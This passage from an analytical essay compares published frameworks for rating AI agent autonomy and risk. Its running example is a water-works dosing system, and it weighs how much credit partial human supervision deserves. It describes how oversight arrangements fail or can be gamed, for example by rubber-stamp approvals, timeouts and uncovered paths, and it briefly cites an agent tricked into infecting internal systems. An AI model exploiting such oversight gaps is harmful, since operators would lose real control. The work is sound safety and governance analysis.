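*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and averages the ratings. On the autonomy dimension, an agent gets 1 if a person is in the loop for every action, 2 if a person is on the loop, and 3 if nobody supervises it in real time.

Their example of a physical agent, a category that includes autonomous vehicles and surgical robots, gets a 3 each for autonomy, authority to act, irreversibility and "blast radius" (how widely a failure could do harm). Low ratings for things like controlling other agents and leaking data bring its average down to 1.92, even though having few ways to leak data doesn't make a driverless car less likely to hit somebody.

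Averaging also hides the effect of supervision, because autonomy is only one of twelve dimensions and can't move the average much, however good or bad the supervisor is. If the company put a human on the loop, the autonomy rating would fall from 3 to 2, but the average would fall only from 1.92 to 1.83. If a human approved every action, the average would fall to 1.75.

Liu and colleagues anticipate this problem by putting an agent in the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any dimension. The physical agent is high-risk with or without a supervisor, because it still scores 3 on three other dimensions. The dosing system would probably be high-risk too, since an overdose can harm the public and nobody can undo it.

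The average never changes the tier. An agent is low-risk only if every rating is 1, in which case the average is also 1. A single 2 is enough for medium risk and a single 3 for high risk. Like Srivastava and Sah, Liu and colleagues effectively use the maximum rating, but they take it over many properties unrelated to supervision. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find this too restrictive, but argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

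The result still depends on who assigns the ratings. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to execute purchases and payments, and their rubric gives a rating of 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet their example of such an agent is rated 1, the rating for systems that only read or advise, which makes it medium-risk. They list subjective scoring as a limitation.

### What the user can do

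Other researchers rate autonomy without turning it into a risk score. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

1. An **operator** directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. A **consultant** gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
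4. An **approver** responds only when the agent is stuck or wants to take a consequential action.
5. An **observer** can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise affect the work.

These levels distinguish between people whom other schemes group together as "on the loop". If the operator at the water works can only shut the AI system off, the operator is an observer and the system is at the highest level of autonomy. An operator who can take over and set the dose by hand has a power that belongs to level 2.

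ARC uses these levels alongside its own ratings, and the two can conflict. A supervisor who can only switch the agent off is on the loop, so the agent gets a 2 for autonomy. But the same agent is at level 5, which automatically makes it high-risk.

Feng and colleagues also warn against giving too much credit for human approval. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent as more dangerous if it can complete a task, such as earning money, entirely by itself. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can do the same task after a user clicks to approve poses a similar risk.

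They propose a certificate as stronger proof than a form. A developer would submit the agent to an independent body with an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent operates at or below a stated level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

In one such test, evaluators first run the agent alone. If it completes enough of its tasks, they rate it level 5. Otherwise they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. The test measures how much help the agent needs, so an incompetent agent can look less autonomous than a capable one with the same supervision. It doesn't measure how many harmful actions the helper would stop, so a company could get an accurate certificate for the dosing system without learning whether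 its operator notices overdoses.

### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) suggest inspecting an agent's code instead of running it, which costs less and avoids the risk of harm during the test. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy, but don't combine the ratings into one score. Two attributes concern the agent's impact (the actions it can take and the environment it runs in). The other three concern oversight (how the agent's parts interact, whether it consults a person, and whether a person can see what it is doing).

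They tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values: an agent can ask for input after every step, consult the user about when to stop, or never wait for a person. Seven applications rated as higher autonomy on this attribute, one as middle and two as lower.

The three researchers who rated the applications agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human input but only 0.30 for possible actions, partly because developers can add tools that are hard to find in the code.

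Even on the setting that looks safest, where an agent asks after every step, it may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. This timeout turns an approval gate into a veto. An inspector would miss it by reading only the main setting but could find it in the rest of the code, which gives code inspection an advantage over relying on a supplier's description.

Hybrid systems are harder to score. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one component that consults a person and others that act without one. For human input, the raters gave Dream Team a higher autonomy rating and GraphRAG a lower one, although their key puts mixed cases in the middle.

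Code inspection also can't show whether anyone is paying attention. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that a proper assessment would have to consider users' needs and competence. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. At the water works, inspecting the code could show what happens to an unanswered request, but not whether the manual switch bypasses the software or the on-call rota has a gap.

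### CASX

*The CASX Framework* (Smith and Leiss, 2026) rates AI systems on capability, autonomy, scale and access. Smith and Leiss designed it for existential risk, but its distinction between autonomy and access is also useful for much smaller harms, such as a chlorine overdose. Autonomy is the degree to which a system pursues goals and plans several steps without a human in the loop. Access is its connection to critical infrastructure, financial networks or physical actuators. An operator who approves each dose reduces the dosing system's autonomy but not its access, because the system is still connected to the pump.

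The definition of autonomy leaves out a person on the loop and supervision that covers only some paths to harm. Read literally, it would give no credit for a veto, since an operator who can cancel a dose doesn't have to confirm it. Smith and Leiss also mix what a system can do with how people supervise it. They list Anthropic's Claude 4.5 as an autonomy milestone because it solves more than 80% of complex software bugs without oversight, but a company could use the same model and require approval at every step.

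### What a human on the loop is worth

The schemes treat the same arrangement very differently, and ask for different evidence of it.

| Scheme | Rating of a human-on-the-loop system | Evidence of the supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Sah | 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 | No fixed requirement, but they suggest measuring detection speed, override ability and the delay of the kill switch |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | 2 out of 5 | A description that matches one of the five steps |
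| Liu and colleagues | 2 out of 3, so at least medium risk | The assessor's judgment, using the rubric |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 if the user has only an off-switch, lower if the user can redirect the agent or take over | An autonomy case and tests by an independent body |
| Cihon and colleagues | Middle or higher autonomy for human input, depending on the setting | The code |
| Smith and Leiss | No separate category | None in the definitions |

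None of these ratings would distinguish an operator who catches 18 of 20 planted errors from one who catches none. Srivastava and Sah's formula can represent that difference in P(H | F, A), but the automation level alone doesn't show it.

### When the risk determines the supervision

Some schemes instead use risk to decide how much supervision a system needs. The EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses a matrix to rate risk by how much the AI's output influences a decision, compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. High risk calls for a human in command, with the AI only supporting the decision. Medium to medium-high risk calls for a human in the loop, and low to medium risk for a human on the loop. The paper's examples include automated loan approval as high risk and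 scheduling patients' appointments as low to medium risk.

This becomes circular if supervision also lowers the risk rating. Suppose the AI system alone determines the chlorine dose. Its influence and the consequences are both high, so the matrix requires a human in command. The water works puts the operator in charge, and the operator relies mainly on hand tests and treats the AI's dose as minor evidence. The AI's influence is now low, which makes the risk medium and allows a human on the loop. But once the operator only watches, the AI system determines the dose again and the matrix requires a human in command, so the cycle can repeat indefinitely without breaking the rules.

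ARC and *Recursive Governance* have a similar problem, because supervision can lower a system's tier, and systems in a lower tier get fewer controls or less testing. Narayanan and Nagaraj call their score "inherent" risk, which risk managers normally define as the risk before any controls, but their autonomy factor already includes the human supervisor.

CASX could become circular too. Its *Companion Website* proposes making oversight mandatory when the four factors cross set thresholds. Its model is the EU's Seveso III Directive, which bases a site's duties on the quantity of hazardous substances it holds, regardless of the operator's record. An AI company could lower its system's autonomy rating by adding an approval button, and so might bring the system below the threshold for mandatory oversight. Seveso avoids this problem because adding a supervisor doesn't change the quantity of hazardous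 substances on site.

Calculating two scores solves this problem. The first leaves out the supervisor and determines how much supervision the system needs. The second estimates the risk that remains with the supervisor included, using whatever detection rate the company can demonstrate. The dosing system's first score would then stay the same whether the operator was at the desk, at home or on holiday.

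## Should partial supervision be scored as full autonomy?

A risk score that accounts for the supervisor depends on how many failures the supervisor stops, which is hard to establish when supervision is partial. One strict rule avoids this problem by giving a system that is partially supervised for a given harm the same autonomy score for that harm as an unsupervised system.

Scoring partial supervision as full autonomy is a good default when nobody knows how many failures happen where there is no supervision. It works badly when a company can show that such failures are rare, because the system then gets the same score with a good supervisor as with none.

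### What the rule requires

To apply the rule, an assessor lists the paths to a harm and checks each one against the six tests of full supervision. If supervision covers every path, the system keeps the normal autonomy score for its supervision regime. Otherwise, it gets the highest autonomy score. The ratings for severity and for the AI system's own failure rate don't change.

Nobody appears to have published the rule in this form, so it is best to treat it as an application of weakest-link scoring. The nearest published basis is Srivastava and Sah, who take the highest of three automation ratings, one of which measures how slowly people detect a failure. If the assessor bases that rating on the worst path, and nobody would ever notice a fault there, both the rating and the overall automation level are 1, as under the strict rule. But Srivastava and Sah don't tell assessors to use the worst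 path, and an assessor who had a typical fault in mind might enter 0.3.

Poretschkin and colleagues use a similar cutoff, counting an application as out of the loop if people can only set it up and decide whether to use it. However, they classify the application as a whole, so one uncovered path wouldn't change the result.

### How much risk partial supervision leaves

Let *c* be the share of harmful failures that happen on covered paths, and *d* the share of those that the supervisor stops. (The earlier formulas used *c* for the share of all faults that the operator stops, which is now *c* × *d*.) The share of failures that still cause harm is

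1 − *c* × *d*

If *c* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.9, the supervisor stops 54% of harmful failures and 46% get through. With full coverage, the same supervisor would let 10% through. The table applies this to a waterworks with one dangerous fault every two years and an operator who stops 90% of faults on covered paths.

| Share of failures covered (*c*) | Share that gets through | One overdose every |
|---|---|---|
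| 0 | 1.00 | 2 years |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 4.3 years |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 7.1 years |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 14 years |
| 1 | 0.10 | 20 years |

Suppose each step on a risk scale is a factor of ten, so that one step separates a yearly accident from one every ten years. Full coverage then lowers the risk by exactly one step. Covering 60% of failures lowers it by a third of a step, which rounds to zero. The strict rule, which gives partial supervision no credit, therefore matches ordinary rounding until the operator covers about 76% of failures. Above that, supervision lowers the risk by more than half a step, so rounding would credit it with a full step while the rule still gives it none.

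As with the alarm filter, a better supervisor can't make up for missing coverage. Even with a perfect supervisor, lowering the risk by one step requires covering at least 90% of failures, and lowering it by two steps requires at least 99%.

### Why coverage counts failures

A company can greatly overstate coverage if it calculates *c* from the share of the system's actions that somebody supervises, which is tempting because actions are easy to count. Suppose the system makes 300 dose changes a day and the operator has time to judge 294 of them, or 98%. The other six come in quick succession when a storm muddies the river. If *c* were 0.98, only 12% of bad doses would get through. But if half of all bad doses occur during those six changes, *c* is 0.5 and 55% get through.

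In general, if a share *u* of actions is unsupervised, and failures are *k* times as common per action there as elsewhere, then

*c* = (1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + *k* × *u*)

With *u* at 0.02, *c* is 0.98 when failures are equally common everywhere. It falls to 0.83 when they are ten times as common in the unsupervised part, and to 0.5 when they are 49 times as common.

Failures are likely to be concentrated where supervision is weakest. Companies find it easiest to supervise slow, routine actions, which an AI system is also most likely to get right. Unfamiliar conditions make errors more common and harder to recognize. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a person on the loop needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one, and in a storm even the correct dose is unusual. An attacker who knew the operator's rota would also choose an hour when nobody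 was on duty.

Supervision can increase the share of remaining failures that fall outside its coverage. In the earlier example, with 0.4 bad decisions and 0.1 analyzer faults a year, coverage is 80% and the town gets 0.14 overdoses a year. Suppose engineers then study the operator's corrections and eliminate three-quarters of the bad decisions. Coverage falls to 50% because half of the remaining faults are in the analyzer, but overdoses fall to 0.11 a year. A lower *c* can therefore accompany a safer plant, so an assessor needs to know the number of failures as well as the share covered.

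The company's own records will tend to overstate *c*, because people miss failures on uncovered paths more often than failures on covered ones. If the log contains twelve bad decisions and three analyzer faults, coverage appears to be 80%. If the analyzer also caused nine brief overdoses that nobody traced, the true figure is 50%. This bias seems to me the best reason to start from zero credit and ask the company for evidence.

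### Shared failures, cheap labels and the burden of proof

A single fault can disable both the AI system and its supervisor. Suppose the AI system fails and sets a bad dose in 1% of weeks, and the operator misses one bad dose in ten. If the operator's misses are unrelated to the system's failures, a bad dose gets through in 0.1% of weeks. If a fifth of the failures also freeze or falsify the operator's screen, the operator misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so a bad dose gets through in 0.28% of weeks. An assessor who knows about the shared fault can count it as an uncovered path, and the ordinary formula then gives the correct risk. The argument for the strict rule is that an assessor who has found one shared fault has probably missed others. That is a guess about how people build plants, and it is weaker where an outside team has searched for shared faults.

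*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) argues that putting a human on the loop could increase "control risk", the difficulty of controlling a system. Developers of a fully autonomous system can program it on the assumption that it must always respond to malfunctions itself. When a person may also step in, it can be unclear during an emergency who should act. The person may also intervene wrongly, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they turned down pumps that were protecting the reactor. Scoring partial supervision as full autonomy can therefore occasionally understate the risk.

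A second argument for the rule is that a company can claim supervision with almost no effort. In the scheme that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose, requiring approval for every action moves a trading agent from the riskiest tier to the safest, whether or not the approver reads anything. Chiodo and colleagues point out that such arrangements can fail for reasons outside the human's control, and want the law to avoid making that person a scapegoat. Under the strict rule, an approval button alone gets no credit. But a company can still get full credit by leaving a path off the list, and because the rule is all or nothing, hiding the last gap improves its score more than it would under a graded scheme. Someone other than the company should therefore check the list.

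The burden of proof should also fall on the company that operates the system. It chooses the supervision, holds the records and saves the money, while the people who drink the water bear the risk. An article in JOLT Digest, the online companion to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that a human's mere presence is not enough. It proposes requiring organizations that use AI to make the collaboration between person and machine genuine, developers to demonstrate technical robustness, and both to monitor systems in use and report failures. The reporting duty would help most with scoring because it would supply the counts needed to estimate *c*.

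OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has a scoring system for security flaws in AI agents called AIVSS. The assessor multiplies a flaw's score by 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong, validated and consistently enforceable. The default is 1, and the assessor must justify anything lower, because protections for AI agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker tricks an agent into infecting a company's internal systems, and the flaw scores 9.9 out of 10 (critical). Partial protections would lower the score to 8.2 (high), and strong ones to 6.6 (medium).

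OWASP therefore gives no credit without evidence, but some credit when evidence shows partial protection. The burden of proof supports this position better than it supports the strict rule, because a company that has shown it stops half of all failures has met the burden for that half.

### The rule overstates average risk

At 60% coverage, the strict rule overstates the harm by a factor of about two, which hardly matters on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. The error grows as supervision improves. If the supervisor covers 99% of failures and stops 99% of those, about 2% get through, and the rule overstates the harm by a factor of about fifty.

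Supervision can make a large difference. Tan and colleagues describe a real estate company whose automated system bought more than 6,000 houses during the pandemic based on inaccurate price forecasts. The company lost more than $420 million, while a competitor that used human supervision was relatively unharmed. The two companies may have differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about how much the supervisors contributed, but a score that treated the companies alike would have missed an important difference.

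Defenders of the strict rule can reply that a risk score is for choosing safeguards and doesn't have to predict the average loss, just as an engineer may design a bridge for twice the expected load. This is reasonable for a single system, but a regulator with fifty water plants and ten inspectors needs to rank the plants. Under the strict rule, a plant with one rare gap in supervision gets the same autonomy score as a plant with no operator, so the inspectors may go to the wrong one. The assessor can reduce this problem by ignoring paths below a stated likelihood, as long as the combined likelihood of all the ignored paths is also below that threshold.

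The rule can also rank two arrangements in the wrong order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. Suppose a company expands an operator's coverage from 60% of failures to all of them, and the extra work cuts the operator's detection rate from 90% to 50%. The share of failures that go undetected rises from 46% to 50%, yet the arrangement now qualifies for credit as full supervision. An assessor should therefore adjust the credit for the measured detection rate, even when every path is supervised.

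### The rule removes the reward for adding supervision

Under the strict rule, if the water works covers 80% of its faults, it gets no credit for reaching 90%. It could dismiss the operator without raising its risk score, although overdoses would rise from 0.14 to 0.5 a year. Covering all the remaining faults would cut the scored risk by a factor of ten, from 0.5 to 0.05, but the real risk would fall by less than a factor of three.

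The rule also distorts spending on the AI system. Srivastava and Sah recommend dividing a safety budget so that the last dollar spent on preventing failures saves as much as the last dollar spent on stopping them. By their formula, preventing a failure is worth more when more failures get through. If the company assumes that all of them get through, halving the number of faults appears to prevent 0.25 overdoses a year. Once the operator's work is counted, it prevents 0.07. The company could therefore pay for a better AI model when a second analyzer would have done more good.

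Supporters of the rule can answer that accidents are expensive, so companies have reason to supervise whatever their score. But accidents at a water works are rare, and the score affects this year's permit. A better answer is to separately require a minimum level of supervision, based on the risk without any supervisor. The company then couldn't dismiss the operator, whatever the strict rule did to its score. This protects existing supervision but still gives the company little reason to improve it gradually.

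### Some functions are too fast for people

No person can approve each correction that keeps a power grid in balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that having a human in the loop is often impractical, such as in chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too quickly. Under the strict rule, all such systems get the highest autonomy score, and their owners can't lower it by hiring people.

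The full-autonomy score is accurate, since nobody can intervene in time, but the system's other protections should count too. Sharma and Pursiainen want such functions to have predefined limits and a fallback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes sandboxing, which restricts how an AI system can affect the world directly. These measures reduce the number of failures or the damage from each, so they should lower those parts of the score but not the autonomy rating.

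At the water works, an interlock on the tank outlet that is out of order 5% of the time would cut overdoses from 0.5 a year to 0.025 without an operator, if its faults are independent. The operator alone cuts them only to 0.14. If a scheme has no place to record the interlock, the strict rule scores the safer plant no better than one with neither safeguard, so an assessor shouldn't use the rule with such a scheme.

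### Autonomy is not the same as danger

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks such as deception and bias make responsible human oversight crucial. The paper defines "fully autonomous" AI as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no such oversight. Under the strict rule, the term covers any system in which nobody can intervene, including a pump controller whose only objective will ever be a chlorine target. The paper's argument doesn't show that systems like the pump controller are dangerous, because they can't develop their own objectives.

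Waymo's driverless taxis show that a system can be highly autonomous without being especially dangerous. The cars have no driver, and although remote staff can help a car that runs into difficulty, they are unlikely to prevent a crash that develops in a second or two. The cars would therefore get the highest autonomy score for injury crashes. Yet *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports company figures showing that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

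The cars did much worse where a freeway was closed or traffic was being held back. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrective actions, but the cars kept entering construction zones afterwards.

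Waymo compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, so the good average is little evidence of how they perform on freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that the software and vehicles keep changing, so results from older miles may not apply to today's cars.

The strict rule would also have given the cars the same autonomy score in the city and on the freeway, because they had no driver in either setting. The difference was in how well they handled construction zones. The rule is easier to defend when a formula multiplies the parts of a risk score, because a low failure rate can then offset a high autonomy score. That offset isn't possible in a scheme such as ARC, where the highest rating on any one dimension makes a system high-risk.

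The freeway incidents do support one part of the case for the rule, that an average can hide failures concentrated where nobody can intervene. A driver who saw the closure would probably have stopped at least one of the three cars. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it has restored supervision in the setting where the failures occurred.

### Other ways to score partial supervision

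An assessor could score each function separately. The score for bad dose decisions would then give credit for the operator's supervision, while the score for analyzer faults would not, so the water works could see where it needs to improve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends more human involvement as the stakes rise, and separate scores suit that design. But a company could split one dangerous function into several that each look acceptable. If the limit is 0.1 overdoses a year per function, a function that causes 0.12 fails, but it would pass if split into two that cause 0.06 each. The assessor should therefore add up the yearly frequencies for each harm and compare the total with a limit. Adding or averaging the scores would be a mistake on many scales. OWASP warns against averaging its own scores because the difference between 5 and 6 doesn't mean the same as the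 difference between 9 and 10.

Another approach gives credit only for measured interventions. If the operator catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the assessor uses the low end of the plausible range, 68%, instead of 90%. With 80% coverage, the estimated share of failures that get through is then 46%, compared with 28% at the higher rate. The company can improve its score by running more tests, and an operator who approves everything gets no credit. But planted errors measure *d* only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. They don't measure *c*, which must come from failure records or the known fault rates of the equipment.

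Reporting two scores, one with the supervisor and one without, keeps the required safeguards from depending on the supervisor. For the water works, the scores would be 0.14 overdoses a year with the supervisor and 0.5 without, and the difference shows how much the town depends on one person. Someone has to decide in advance what each score is for, or the company will quote whichever it prefers. The score with the supervisor still needs evidence, since it depends on *c* and *d*.

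The assessor can combine these methods by calculating the frequency for each path, giving credit only at the measured rate, and reporting the total alongside the figure for an unsupervised system. When the company has no measurements, the credit is zero and the result is the same as under the strict rule.

### Scoring the dosing system

Suppose the town lets the AI system set doses only if the expected rate of overdoses is below one every ten years, or 0.1 a year. The plant has no interlock on the tank outlet, and the company has fixed the slow response at night. As before, the operator stops nine in ten of the 0.4 bad decisions a year and none of the 0.1 analyzer faults.

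The company can install a second analyzer of a different type and set the system to switch to the conventional controller when the two disagree. Suppose this removes three-quarters of the dangerous analyzer faults and leaves only slow drifts that affect both instruments, which happen 0.025 times a year. The company can then add a daily hand test, which lets the operator stop nine in ten of those drifts too.

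| Version of the plant | Overdoses a year, strict rule | Overdoses a year, credit by path | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 0.5 | 0.14 | Both refuse |
| Second analyzer | 0.425 | 0.065 | Strict rule refuses, credit by path allows |
| Second analyzer and daily hand test | 0.0425 | 0.0425 | Both allow |

The decision changes only in the middle row, where supervision is partial but the gap is small. For the original plant, with one dangerous fault every two years, the two methods would lead to different decisions only if the operator covered more than 89% of faults.

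The middle row also depends on how well the company has tested its operator. If the operator caught 18 out of 20 in testing, the assessor uses 68%, the low end of the range, and gets about 0.15 overdoses a year, so the plant fails under credit by path as well. If the operator caught all 20, the low end is about 83%, the estimate falls to 0.09, and the plant narrowly passes.

The estimate for the remaining analyzer faults matters just as much. Even if the operator stops nine in ten bad decisions, the plant won't be approved if these faults exceed 0.06 a year, a little over twice the assumed rate. One plant's records can't confirm a rate of one fault every forty years, so the company would need data from many similar analyzers. It would probably be easier to start the daily hand test, which takes five minutes and gets the plant approved under either method.
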